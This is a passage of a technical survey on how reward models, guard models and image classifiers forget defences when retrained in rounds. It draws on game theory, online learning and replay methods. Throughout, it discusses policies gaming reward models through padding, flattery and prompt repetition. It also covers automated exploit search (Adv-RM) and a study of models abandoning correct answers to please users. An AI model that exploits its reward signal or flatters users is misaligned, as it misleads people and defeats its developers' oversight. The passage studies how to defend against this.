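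This result helps to separate the effect of older data from that of more data, which Wolf and colleagues' experiment could not do because their accumulating reward model had both. Here, the method that picks one attack per batch made the same number of passes through the images as training on the newest attack alone, and took slightly less time in total, so its advantage must come from what it trained on.

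### Similar attacks protect each other

Accuracy under l2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.45% when the classifier trained on spatial distortion, then recovered to 70.53% when it trained on l-infinity attacks, although that update included no l2 attacks. The two attacks are closely related because both change pixel values directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each from 0 to 255. If an l2 attack spreads its full allowance evenly, each value changes by about 2, well within the l-infinity limit of 8. A classifier that learns to withstand l-infinity attacks therefore also learns to withstand many l2 attacks.

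The separate experiment supports this explanation. The classifier trained from scratch against l-infinity alone scored 59.36% under l2, even though it had not been trained on l2 attacks. The other classifier recovered to a higher score, 70.53%, so it may also have retained some of its original l2 training.

How much a classifier forgets therefore depends on how much the new attack resembles the old ones, as well as on how long ago it trained on them. By the end, l2 was the oldest attack, yet the classifier had lost only three points on it, compared with 51 on spatial distortion. If reward models behave similarly, a patch against answers that restate the question might restore a lost penalty on long closing summaries, while a patch against flattery would help less. A penalty may also survive several rounds because of the order in which developers happened to find the exploits.

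Backward transfer, the average change in performance on earlier tasks since the model trained on them, does not show the fall and recovery on l2. It is −21.9 points when the model trains only on the newest attack and −1.3 when it trains on all known attacks.

### Limiting how far an attack moves the output

Dai and colleagues also tried to reduce forgetting without training on old attacks. Their method is based on a classifier's logits, the scores it gives each class before it converts them into probabilities. They proved that if the classifier's average loss is higher under an old attack than under a new one, then with high probability

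L_old − L_new ≤ M × (d_old + d_new) + D

Here d_old and d_new are the greatest distances that each attack can move the logits, averaged over a sample of images. M is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as the logits move, and D allows for sampling error and shrinks as the sample grows. An attack can raise the loss only by moving the logits, so if neither attack moves them far, both losses stay close to the loss on unaltered images and therefore to each other.

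The researchers therefore added a regulariser, an extra term in the training loss that penalises how far the current attack moves the logits. When training uses only the newest attack, the regulariser directly limits d_new but not d_old. Suppose M is 1, the old attack can move the logits by 3, and the new one can move them by 0.5. Ignoring D, the gap between the losses can be as large as 3.5. Reducing the new attack's 0.5 to 0.1 lowers that limit only to 3.1. The method preserves an old defence only if steadying the classifier against the new attack also steadies it against the old one.

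The regulariser helped to some extent. With it, training on spatial distortion cut l2 accuracy by 8 points instead of 24. The regularised classifier also scored 48.23% under spatial distortion before it had trained on that attack, compared with 2.08% without the regulariser. But later updates still reduced accuracy under spatial distortion, from 61.5% after training on it to 47.33% and then 25.77%, well below the initial 48.23%.

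The table compares the final classifiers:

| Attacks used in each update | Accuracy under spatial distortion | Worst-case accuracy | Hours for the three updates | Hours including initial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest only | 3.93% | 2.49% | 7.5 | 16.1 |
| Newest only, with regulariser | 25.77% | 19.20% | 10.7 | 27.9 |
| One known attack per batch | 44.81% | 29.44% | 7.0 | 15.7 |
| One known attack per batch, with regulariser | 58.50% | 34.92% | 9.7 | 26.9 |
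| All known attacks | 57.53% | 36.02% | 18.1 | 26.8 |

Training with one known attack picked per batch gave better worst-case accuracy than regularised training on the newest attack, and took a little over half the total time. Combining the two methods came close to the accuracy of training on all known attacks. The combination saved no time over these four attacks because the regulariser roughly doubled the initial training time, but its updates were faster, so it would save time as more attacks arrived.

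Retraining from scratch against all four attacks at once gave a worst-case accuracy of 37.44% after 61 hours, only slightly better than fine-tuning on all known attacks. On two other image datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, training from scratch did better than regularised fine-tuning. The researchers leave open which approach is better in general.

A reward model would need a different version of the regulariser. An altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the classifier's output should not change, but a padded answer is worse than the original, so the reward model should give it a lower score. Training the reward model to score both answers the same would remove the advantage of padding but would not penalise it.

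### The order of attacks

Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Defense without Forgetting*, had already shown that the order in which a classifier trains against attacks can matter. They used two attacks that change pixel values. The weaker one, FGSM, makes a single change in the direction that raises the classifier's loss, while the stronger, PGD, makes many small changes and recalculates the direction each time. On images of handwritten digits, a classifier trained against PGD and then FGSM had only 2.56% accuracy under PGD. In the reverse order, accuracy under FGSM stayed at 96.48%.

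A classifier that withstands PGD's longer search will usually withstand FGSM's single step too, so training on PGD also maintains the defence against FGSM. The reverse is not true, and Zhou and Hua suggest that classifiers easily overfit to the simpler attack. Similarly, a reward model that learns to penalise subtle flattery might lose some of that ability if a later patch contains only crude examples. But the order of training does not always matter. On CIFAR-100, training on PGD and then FGSM left accuracy under PGD at 20.89%, almost the same as the 21.45% from training on both together.

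Developers may be unable to keep old data for privacy or legal reasons, so Zhou and Hua propose a substitute called pseudo-replay. It adds noise to images altered by the new attack, rotates or crops them, or blends two together. The new classifier then learns to match the previous one's outputs on these images. On the digits, this kept accuracy under PGD at 96.25%. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under the older attack from 17.14% to 43.00%, but lowered accuracy under the newer one from 60.24% to 52.26%.

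Pseudo-replay works here partly because images altered by either attack remain close to the same originals, so new images can replace old ones. Preference data may lack this advantage. If a round of data on flattery contains no padded answers, the old reward model's scores for that data may reveal little about its penalty on padding.

Adversarial training can also speed up the forgetting of earlier classes. Mi, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner*, trained classifiers on new classes of CIFAR-10 images in stages and stored some of the old images for rehearsal. With 200 stored images, accuracy on unaltered images of earlier classes fell by an average of 60 points. Adding adversarial training increased the fall to 81 points. Attacks raise the old classes' scores on images of new classes, so training on the correct labels pushes those scores down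 harder. Storing 5,120 images instead reduced the fall to 38 points. Even then, accuracy under attack was only 27%, compared with 51% when the classifier learned all the classes together.

### Several rounds of language-model safety training

Developers also retrain language models and their safety filters in rounds, as people discover new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). The published studies mostly keep the old examples in their training data, so they show that old defences can last, but not how quickly those defences would disappear without the examples.

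The longest record comes from a guard model, a classifier that screens a language model's inputs and outputs. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports six updates to one such model for the security company Sangfor, beginning in April 2026. Each update started again from the same base model and trained it on all the examples retained so far. On the first new threat, the model's F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both missed threats and false alarms, rose from 72.68 to 96.65 in the first round. It never fell below 95.23 in later rounds and ended at 96.24.

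The release rule partly explains this stability. The developers could deploy a new version only if its F1 fell by no more than five points on every earlier threat. In the fifth round, F1 on the first threat was 93.76 after the main training stage. A second stage, which again used all the accumulated data, raised it to 96.41. Keeping the old examples therefore let the developers reverse a decline, though it did not prevent every one.

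Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, retrained the language model itself. To limit forgetting, they restarted from the original model in each of two rounds and trained it on a growing store of successful attacks, along with ordinary helpful conversations. They tested six known attacks. The most effective one initially succeeded 68.5% of the time and never succeeded after either round. The other five initially succeeded at most 4% of the time, so the test had little scope to reveal forgetting.

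Keeping only part of the old data can reduce detection. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of data and then retrained it weekly on everything collected so far. Over ten months it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts, compared with 95.8% for a detector that they never updated. To save computation, they also tried keeping only the half of the data that the detector was least certain about. At a 1% false alarm rate, this lowered detection from 99.8% to 97.8%, slightly below the 98.0% of the detector without updates.

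A rule like this tends to discard the examples that patched earlier attacks, because a detector is confident about attacks it has already learned to recognise. Piet and colleagues explain the decline differently. They argue that because their detector labelled its own new training data, it needs all the data to avoid learning from its own mistakes. They did not score old attacks separately, so the result does not show which explanation is right.

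Developers can also reduce how much a guard model has to remember by giving it the relevant safety rules along with each text it judges, as in *BabelSafe* (2026). After an update that added new rules, that model's F1 on the harder of two sets of user requests was 0.90 for both old and new rules. The comparison does not include scores from before the update, so performance on the old rules might have fallen to 0.90.

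The study closest to the replace rule is *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025), which updated one small guard model on ten kinds of attack in turn, without replaying earlier ones. The guard blocked every test prompt, but the study tested each attack immediately after training on it, so the perfect scores show how well the guard learned each attack, not whether it retained what it had learned about earlier ones.

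In another experiment, the researchers updated the same starting model separately on each kind of attack, then tested it on ordinary prompts. F1 was about 85% when they trained only a small set of added weights and 80% when they trained the whole model. A guard that called every prompt unsafe would also score about 80%, because the test contained 640 unsafe prompts and 314 safe ones. Every update consisted of attacks labelled unsafe, so the fully retrained guard may have learned to block nearly everything, which would be worse than partial forgetting.

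The same thing could make a reward model appear to have kept an old patch. If it has learned to give every long answer a low score, it will rank a concise answer above a padded one in every test pair. A test set for padding should therefore include questions where annotators preferred the longer answer because it contained something useful.

### What carries over to reward models

In adversarial training, as in preference learning, old labels remain correct. An altered image of a cat should still be classified as a cat after training moves to a new attack, so Dai and colleagues' classifier was making real errors when it lost its defence against spatial distortion. Even occasional training on the old attack prevented much of the loss. This is good evidence that a warm start alone may not preserve a patch.

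The experiments provide less evidence about how soon a policy would exploit a similar loss of robustness in a reward model. Many image attacks use the classifier's gradients to find the most damaging change to each image, so they exploit a lost defence almost immediately. A policy receives only scores, so its search may take much longer. The fall to 3.93% measures how vulnerable the classifier had become, but an equally vulnerable reward model might go unexploited for a while.

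Dai and colleagues kept the program that generates the old attack and used it to produce new examples against the current classifier at every step. Stored preference pairs, by contrast, contain only padding that an earlier policy wrote, so they may miss new variants unless developers can also generate new padded answers. Image researchers also know in advance which kinds of attack they will test, while developers don't always know which exploits they will face.

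The language-model studies are closer to reward modelling because they fine-tune language models on labelled text. But guard models classify texts as safe or unsafe instead of ranking two answers, and the studies that tracked old threats over several rounds retrained from a fresh start with the old data included. The clearest measurements of forgetting come from image classifiers that continued training from their earlier weights, so they do not show how much a fresh reward model would relearn about an old exploit from new preference pairs alone.

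## Why answering only the latest opponent can lead to cycles

Retraining in rounds is a game between developers, who decide what the reward model penalises, and a policy that is then trained to maximise the reward model's score. Game theory predicts when such a game cycles and when it settles. The outcome depends on whether developers keep old data, and also on the reward model's capacity, the shape of its loss and how sharply the policy changes in response to each new version.

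### A game with two exploits

Suppose the policy can either pad its answers or flatter the user, and each exploit earns 1 point minus the penalty on it. The developers have one unit of penalty, which they can put on one exploit or split between the two. Each round, the developers set the penalties first, and the policy then uses whichever exploit earns more. The developers lose as many points as the policy earns.

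Developers who penalise only the exploit they saw last lose 1 point every round, because the policy always switches to the other exploit. In this best-response cycle, each side chooses the best reply to the other's last move, and both are back where they began after two rounds.

Averaging two successive reward models from this cycle puts half a unit of penalty on each of the two exploits, so the developers concede 1/2. No other split does better, because at least one of the two penalties must be 1/2 or less. If the unit is split among n exploits, the smallest penalty is at most 1/n, so the developers concede at least 1 − 1/n.

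The one-unit limit represents a reward model without the capacity to penalise both exploits, like the straight-line discriminator in the Dirac GAN. If the model can fully penalise both and is trained on all the data, it has examples of both exploits by round three, and the developers concede nothing from then on. Under the replace rule with a fresh start, the two exploits still alternate even with this capacity, as in the three-weight example.

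Keeping all the preference data does not stop the cycle if the reward model lacks the capacity to fully penalize both exploits at once. If it has only one unit of penalty to assign, the best fit to past rounds puts the whole unit on the exploit that the policy has used more often. The policy then switches to the other exploit until the counts are equal, and the cycle continues.

| Developers' rule | Penalties from round three | Conceded per round |
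|---|---|---|
| Latest exploit only | 1 on one exploit | 1 |
| Average of two successive models | 1/2 on each | 1/2 |
| Best fit to all data, one unit available | 1 on one exploit | 1 |
| Best fit to all data, room for both penalties | 1 on each | 0 |

Keeping only recent rounds slows the cycle without ending it. Suppose the reward model can learn to penalise both padding and flattery, and the developers retrain it from scratch on the last five rounds. The policy pads in round 1 and flatters in round 2. The reward model penalises both exploits in rounds 3 to 6, so neither appears in the new data. By round 7 the padding examples have dropped out of the training data, so the policy pads again, and in round 8 it flatters again for the same reason. The policy therefore exploits the reward model in two rounds out of every six. With n exploits and training data from the last k rounds, where k is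 at least n, it does so in n rounds out of every k + 1.

### Fictitious play

Around 1950, the mathematician George Brown proposed fictitious play as a way out of best-response cycles. Two players repeat a game, and each chooses the option that would do best against the opponent's past choices taken together. If an opponent has padded in 60 rounds and flattered in 40, the player responds as if the opponent pads 60% of the time and flatters 40% of the time.

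Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that fictitious play converges to the value of any zero-sum game (one in which each side's gain is the other's loss) with finitely many options. The value is the average payoff that each side can secure by mixing its options in the right proportions. In the penalty game it is 1/2. Fictitious play gives two estimates of the value: the most the policy could earn against the average of all past penalties, and the least the developers could concede against the average of the policy's past choices. The value always lies between these estimates, and both approach it as play continues.

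*Approximating the Solution*, a set of UCLA lecture notes, works through a game whose value is 0.5. The lower and upper estimates are −1 and 2 after one round, and 0.27 and 0.60 after 15. By then, the lower estimate had fallen back from 0.38 in round 13.

The theorem is about average play. In the penalty game, the developers' average over 100 rounds can be an even split even though each reward model put its whole penalty on one exploit. Developers who train the next policy against only the latest model get no benefit from that average. To use it, they would have to score answers with all the saved models together, as Wolf and colleagues did.

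The order of moves weakens the guarantee further. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown had the players update in turn, which resembles RLHF, whereas later work mostly has them update together. Robinson's proof covers both versions. In both, however, the policy would respond to the average of all past reward models, while a real policy trains against the current one. In an exercise from the lecture notes, an opponent who can predict a fictitious player's next move earns about 1.17 per round, exactly twice the game's value of about 0.59. The fictitious player's choices still average out to the optimal mix, but each one is wrong against the opponent's move in that round. A policy in the penalty game likewise earns 1 instead of 1/2.

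Convergence can also be very slow. The general bound based on Robinson's proof shrinks as t^(−1/(m+n−2)) after t rounds, where m and n are the numbers of options. With ten exploits and ten possible penalties, halving the bound takes 2^18, or about 262,000, times as many rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the true rate was always at least as fast as t^(−1/2). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, proved that no single power of t gives a rate guaranteed for every game. In one of their games, with 20 options per player, cutting the distance between the two estimates tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times at Karlin's rate. They built these games to converge slowly. Simpler games, including a version of the penalty game, reach Karlin's rate if ties always break the same way, but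 even that rate is too slow to help developers who retrain a reward model four or five times.

RLHF is not strictly zero-sum either, because a good answer can earn a high score and also satisfy the annotators. Outside zero-sum games, even the averages in fictitious play can fail to settle. Berger cites an example of this by the economist Lloyd Shapley, in which each player has three options.

### Regret and following the leader

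Online learning theory makes no assumption about how the opponent chooses. A learner makes a choice each round, then finds out the loss. Its regret after T rounds is

regret = total loss of the choices made − total loss of the best single choice in hindsight

If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice, or falls below it. The simplest strategy, follow-the-leader, is to choose whatever would have had the lowest total loss so far. For a reward model, this means keeping all the data and refitting the model to all of it each round.

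Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces the strategy with a guessing game. Each round the learner guesses a number between 0 and 1, an adversary reveals the true number, and the loss is the squared difference. Follow-the-leader guesses the average of all the numbers so far, and its regret is at most

4 + 4 ln T

The bound on total regret is about 22 after 100 rounds and 41 after 10,000, so the bound on average regret falls from 0.22 to 0.004 per round. It holds even if the adversary sees each guess before choosing, as the policy can here. The adversary can make any one guess look bad, but the learner guesses the average of past numbers, and one new number moves an average of t numbers by at most about 1/t.

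The same reasoning applies to any strongly convex loss, meaning one that curves upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. If that minimum curvature is γ and the slope of the loss never exceeds G, then according to *The Interplay Between Stability and Regret in Online Learning* (2012) the regret of follow-the-leader is at most

(2G² / γ) × (1 + ln T)

The guarantee does not hold without curvature. In Orabona's counterexample, the learner chooses x between −1 and 1 and the loss is z × x, where z is −0.5 in the first round and then alternates between 1 and −1. After the first round, the best past choice is x = 1, so the learner plays it in round two and loses 1 point. The best past choice is then x = −1, which loses 1 point in round three, and the learner keeps switching and losing 1 point in every later round. Choosing x = 0 throughout would have lost nothing, so the regret after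 T rounds is at least T − 1.5.

The penalty game with one unit has the same flaw because the amount conceded is linear in the penalty. Developers who follow the leader concede 100 points in 100 rounds, but they would have conceded 50 with an even split in every round.

Reward models fall between these cases. The curvature of the Bradley-Terry loss is P × (1 − P), where P is the predicted probability of the annotator's choice. It is 0.25 when two answers have equal scores, falls to about 0.045 when one leads by three points, and keeps shrinking as the lead grows. The loss is therefore strongly convex only if something limits the scores, and only for features that differ between the paired answers.

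Online gradient descent, which Orabona also covers, can keep regret low without reusing old data. It starts from the last choice and takes a small step to reduce the newest loss. With a suitable step size, its regret is at most D × G × √T for any convex loss, where D is the greatest distance between two allowed choices. In the counterexample, its regret after 100 rounds is at most 20, while that of follow-the-leader is at least 98.5.

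For reward models, this is the replace rule with a warm start and very small updates. The penalties in the one-unit game would stay near an even split because no single round could move them far. An even split concedes 1/2 whichever exploit the policy uses, so developers with low average regret concede little more than 1/2 per round, even though the policy moves second. This fits the experiment by Hong and colleagues, in which a reward model stayed accurate when it was updated often on only current data. However, the bound is useful only over many updates. In the counterexample, it allows an average regret of 0.02 after 10,000 steps but 0.63 after ten. Developers who train a reward model to convergence a few times cannot rely on the bound, because they are not taking small steps.

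### DAgger and data that depend on the learner

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) applied follow-the-leader to learners whose mistakes change the data they receive next. They trained controllers to imitate an expert, for example in steering a kart around a track in a video game. A controller trained only on the expert's laps has little data from the edge of the track, so one mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs at a rate of ε per step in the expert's situations, its extra loss over H steps can grow to H² × ε.

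DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) runs the current controller, records what the expert would have done in each situation the controller reached, adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains on the whole collection. Accumulating preference data follows the same pattern, with annotators in place of the expert.

Ross and colleagues proved that if the loss is bounded and strongly convex, after a number of iterations roughly proportional to H, at least one controller in the sequence performs well in the situations it creates. Its loss there exceeds ε_N by at most O(1/H), where ε_N is the loss of the best single controller on the situations from all N iterations. The good controller may not be the last one, so DAgger picks the best by validation. An equivalent check for reward models would require optimising a policy against each candidate. The guarantee is also weak when ε_N is large, as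 in the penalty game with one unit, where even the best fixed model concedes 1/2.

In the kart game, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the track after 15 iterations, while extra laps by the expert brought no improvement. Ross and colleagues also tested a version of an older method, SEARN, that replaces the controller at each iteration with one trained only on the latest run. In *Super Mario Bros.* it was unstable and did worse than DAgger. In handwriting recognition it did about as well, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that the learner had little influence on its own data in that task because its previous guess at a letter was only a small part of the next input, and the rest was the image. Training on the latest data alone may be safe when a model barely affects its next input.

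### When retraining on the latest data converges

The theory of performative prediction makes this idea precise for models whose predictions change the data on which developers later retrain them. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (*Performative Prediction*, 2020) studied what happens under the replace rule, where the bank repeatedly fits a new model to the data produced under the last one. As before, a stable model is one that retraining leaves unchanged.

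Their main theorem has three conditions:

- Moving the model's parameters by a distance d shifts the data distribution by at most ε × d.
- The gradient of the loss changes at most L times as fast as the parameters or the data.
- The loss is strongly convex in the parameters, with curvature of at least γ.

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ε × L / γ. If this ratio is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model. At a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail to converge if the loss lacks smoothness or strong convexity, or if the ratio is 1 or more.

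One of their examples of failure is almost the penalty game. The model is a number θ between 0 and 1, the loss is the squared difference between θ and an outcome, and the outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. We can read θ as the share of the penalty on padding and an outcome of 1 as the policy choosing to pad. Retraining on the latest outcome alternates for ever. The last column shows what happens if the developers fit all the outcomes so far:

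| Retraining | θ from latest data | θ from all data |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.43 |

When all the preference data is kept, θ approaches 1/2, the best possible value in this example, although no stable model exists. Follow-the-leader failed in the one-unit game because a linear loss favours all-or-nothing penalties, whereas the squared loss allows a gradual shift.

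The latest-data column alternates because the policy switches completely when θ crosses 1/2. A KL penalty would soften the switch. If the original policy pads and flatters equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β pads in a share of answers equal to

1 / (1 + exp((2θ − 1) / β))

In this example ε is 1/(2β) and L equals γ, so the theorem guarantees convergence whenever β is above 0.5. With β = 1, retraining on the latest data moves θ from 1 to 0.27, then to 0.61, 0.44 and 0.53. With β = 0.1, θ keeps jumping between almost 0 and almost 1. A strong KL penalty (a large β) can therefore stop the cycle without any old data.

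Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, examined how much earlier datasets help. In their main setting the data depend on the model's predictions, and convergence depends on the ratio

r = √ε × M / γ

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in predictions, M is the steepest slope of the loss, and γ is its minimum curvature, both with respect to the predictions. Retraining on the latest dataset converges if r is below 1, and for some problems it never converges if r is above 1. Training on an equal mixture of the last two datasets converges if r is below 2/√3, or about 1.155. The second result needs a somewhat stronger condition on how the data respond, so the two limits on r are exactly comparable only when the two conditions nearly coincide. The researchers also proved convergence for mixtures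 of more datasets, but their best guarantee was for two.

The proven gain is thus about 15%. Larger gains may be possible, but for some problems in this setting, no weighted combination of past datasets can reduce the error to less than about 0.42 × r times its previous value per round. Under Perdomo and colleagues' conditions, the corresponding limit is half the latest-data ratio, so a ratio of 0.8 could fall to 0.4 at best. This limit doesn't show that old data helps under those conditions. In a simulation of loan applicants who adapt to a credit model, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, especially in early rounds. Longer histories helped further, but by less each time.

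These theorems fit best when the policy is restarted, because a policy that continues training also depends on earlier reward models. Khorsandi and colleagues describe a 2022 extension by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj in which the data depend on both the model and the previous state of the population, and retraining still converges if neither influence is too strong.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee quality. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal. For example, a reward model could become stable because every answer is padded, so no preference pairs differ in padding. Perdomo and colleagues' conditions exclude this case because a loss that ignores padding has no curvature in that direction, but real preference data may not meet those conditions.

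### What the theory leaves out

Most of these guarantees assume that each retraining finds the best possible model, which nobody can promise for a neural network. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) brought the theory closer to practice by requiring strong convexity in a network's predictions instead of its weights. Khorsandi and colleagues' version of the theorem still assumes that averaging the predictions of any two allowed models gives another allowed model, which is generally false for networks of a fixed size. These theorems also don't describe a warm-started network that loses an old penalty because training stopped at one of many possible solutions.

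Labels are a second difficulty. Perdomo and colleagues extended their theorem to finite samples, but the number of examples required grows exponentially with the dimension of the data, so the extension is useless for text. Random disagreement among annotators is a milder problem, which accumulating data reduces. If 80% of annotators prefer concise answers, an estimate of that share has a standard error of 4 percentage points with 100 pairs and 2 with 400. More data does not correct consistent mistakes. If most annotators prefer padded answers, follow-the-leader will reward padding with increasing confidence and still have low regret, because regret measures the fit to the labels.

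The penalty game also has only two exploits. If a reward model with enough capacity has n exploits, developers who keep all the data concede at most n times, while those who keep only the latest round can concede for ever. But if the policy finds a new exploit every round, both groups concede every round, and old data only prevent repeats. Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment came close to this. Low regret can still mean large losses in that situation. If developers spread one unit of penalty evenly over 100 exploits, they concede 0.99 per round, and no fixed split can guarantee less. The theory doesn't show how to estimate n for a real reward model. With five exploits, keeping all the data would end the problem within a few rounds, but with thousands, developers would still be patching new ones when the project finished.

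## Which old preferences to keep, and what can replace them

The simplest way to preserve a patch is to accumulate every preference pair, but training then takes longer each round. If each round adds 1,000 pairs and training on 1,000 pairs takes an hour, ten rounds of accumulation take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 hours, compared with 10 hours under the replace rule. Storage is rarely an obstacle, since 1,000 pairs of 500-word answers take up about 6 megabytes.

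### Training on everything

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, compared training on all the data with training only on a patch of about 7,400 correctly labelled errors. The errors came from a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 74,000 pairs of answers, mostly to harmful requests, in which the safer answer should win. To find them, Pathmanathan and Huang had a language model rewrite answers from the data. At each step, the language model chose one of the five most probable next tokens that pushed the reward model's score in the wrong direction while keeping the text readable. In one case, a refusal with scrambled capitals scored below an answer explaining how to attack a bank.

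| Reward model | Accuracy on ordinary test pairs |
|---|---|
| Before the patch | 68.75% |
| Fresh start, old data and patch | 67.01% |
| Warm start, patch only | 51.51% |
| Warm start, patch only, with a penalty for drifting from the old model | 52.32% |

Guessing would score 50%, and the standard error with 512 test pairs is about 2 points, so training on the patch alone left a reward model that ranked ordinary answers little better than chance. This is strong evidence that a warm-started reward model can need its old data, but the test measured how well the model ranked ordinary answers, not whether an exploit returned. The patch was also unusually harsh because every pair in it contradicted the old model's ranking.

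Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, accumulated patches while deliberately searching for new exploits. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy against two reward models. The attacker earns

R1(x, y) − λ R2(x, y)

as long as the target model's score, R1, is above average for the prompt. The weight λ was between 8 and 12, so the attacker looks for answers that the target model likes and the second model strongly dislikes. The researchers paired these answers with ordinary ones and labelled the ordinary ones better, without asking annotators. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it, added the new pairs to the collection and trained again. After two rounds the attack no longer worked.

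Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The full procedure took 672 hours on A100 graphics processors, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Each round added 224 hours, 192 for the attack and 32 for retraining the reward model, so finding exploits took far more processor time than keeping the old examples of them.

The reward model may still have had exploits when the attack failed after two rounds. The attacker is rewarded only where the two models disagree, so if both score padding too highly, it gets no reward for padding. The exploits it found also differed between reward models. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation.

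A later comparison found that other exploits do survive. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained policies on reward models repaired with Adv-RM and tested whether they kept to correct answers when a user disagreed. A Llama model abandoned correct answers in 34.1% of cases before reinforcement learning, 67.6% after training with an unrepaired reward model, and 47.6% after training with a repaired one. The researchers attribute the remaining flattery to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data.

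Adv-RM also doesn't show whether the second round still needed the first round's pairs, because Bukharin and colleagues never removed them. As they added more pairs, performance peaked at around 1,000 and then fell. They suggest this was because the examples were too alike.

### Sharing a fixed number of places

Sampling saves this time but dilutes the patch. If 5% of the round 1 pairs form a patch against padding, and a sample of 1,000 pairs is drawn equally from all rounds, the sample contains on average 50/t patch pairs after t rounds, which is 50 after one round, about 12 after four and 5 after ten.

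Whether five pairs are enough depends on what the other 995 teach about length. Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 pairs favour a longer answer for some reason that the reward model cannot detect, so that it credits the length. If the reward model has a single weight for length, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to n patch pairs and m opposing pairs sets that weight to

ln(m / n)

| Rounds so far | Sampling equally | Accumulating | Sampling with 50 places reserved |
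|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 against 20: −0.92 | 50 against 20: −0.92 | 50 against 20: −0.92 |
| 4 | 12.5 against 20: +0.47 | 50 against 80: +0.47 | 50 against 20: −0.92 |
| 10 | 5 against 20: +1.39 | 50 against 200: +1.39 | 50 against 20: −0.92 |

By round 4 the reward model rewards length again, and accumulating does no better than sampling, because the opposing pairs accumulate too. A real reward model has many more features to tell padding from useful detail, so its penalty may last much longer. But the example shows that keeping every pair in a patch can fail if the patch's share of the data keeps shrinking.

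A reserved quota prevents this by giving each known exploit a fixed number of places. The medical-imaging study *Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) tests a related method that keeps common classes from taking up too much of a limited store of old images. With quotas of 50 places each, however, 20 exploits would fill all 1,000 places and leave no room for ordinary preferences. Developers also have to recognise an exploit before they can reserve places for it. A reward model that sees the same 50 pairs every round may memorise them, though drawing a different 50 from a larger archive each time would reduce that risk.

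Reservoir sampling gives every pair an equal chance of being kept without requiring an archive. Once the store is full, the nth pair to arrive is added with probability 1,000/n and replaces a pair chosen at random. The patch shrinks as it does under equal sampling, but discarded pairs can't be recovered. After 50 rounds, each patch pair has a 2% chance of remaining in the store, and the chance that all 50 are gone is about 0.98^50, or 36%. Developers who keep the full archive and draw a new sample each round can recover from an unlucky draw. Since the text takes up little space, a reservoir makes sense mainly when privacy or legal rules limit what developers may store.

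### How small a share of old data can work

Studies of language models have found large benefits from small amounts of rehearsal. *COPR* (2024) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned human preferences about answers to questions, then summaries, then film reviews. The researchers stored 1% to 10% of the earlier data and used it to keep the model close to the best policy for each earlier task.

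| Share of old data stored | Average score on the three tasks | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.764 | −0.041 |
| 2% | 0.778 | −0.022 |
| 5% | 0.774 | −0.029 |
| 10% | 0.784 | −0.019 |

Without the constraint based on stored examples, the average score was 0.700, so storing 1% gave about three quarters of the gain from storing 10%. But 1% of the first task's data was about 350 examples, far more than the handful of padding pairs left in the sampling example. The experiment also trained the policy directly on human rankings, without a learned reward model.

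Rehearsal can reduce forgetting more when combined with a penalty for drifting from the old model. In *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), mixing in text that approximated a language model's original training data cut forgetting about threefold. Adding a light drift penalty increased the reduction to more than sevenfold, without impairing learning of the new task.

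The little evidence on reward models suggests keeping a larger share of old preferences. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) describes groups of language models that learn to work together from several rounds of preferences. The researchers used a decay factor to set how heavily they sampled older rounds, from 0 (only the latest round) to 1 (all rounds equally). The best value was above 0.5 in all four domains for the method that trains a reward model, but between 0 and 0.2 in most tasks for a method that trains the language models directly on preferences. If each round's weight is the decay factor times that of the round after it, a value of 0.5 gives older rounds close to half of the sample as rounds accumulate. The researchers suggest that the reward model needs more varied data. Using only data from earlier rounds made performance worse, so the benefit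 came from mixing old and new data.

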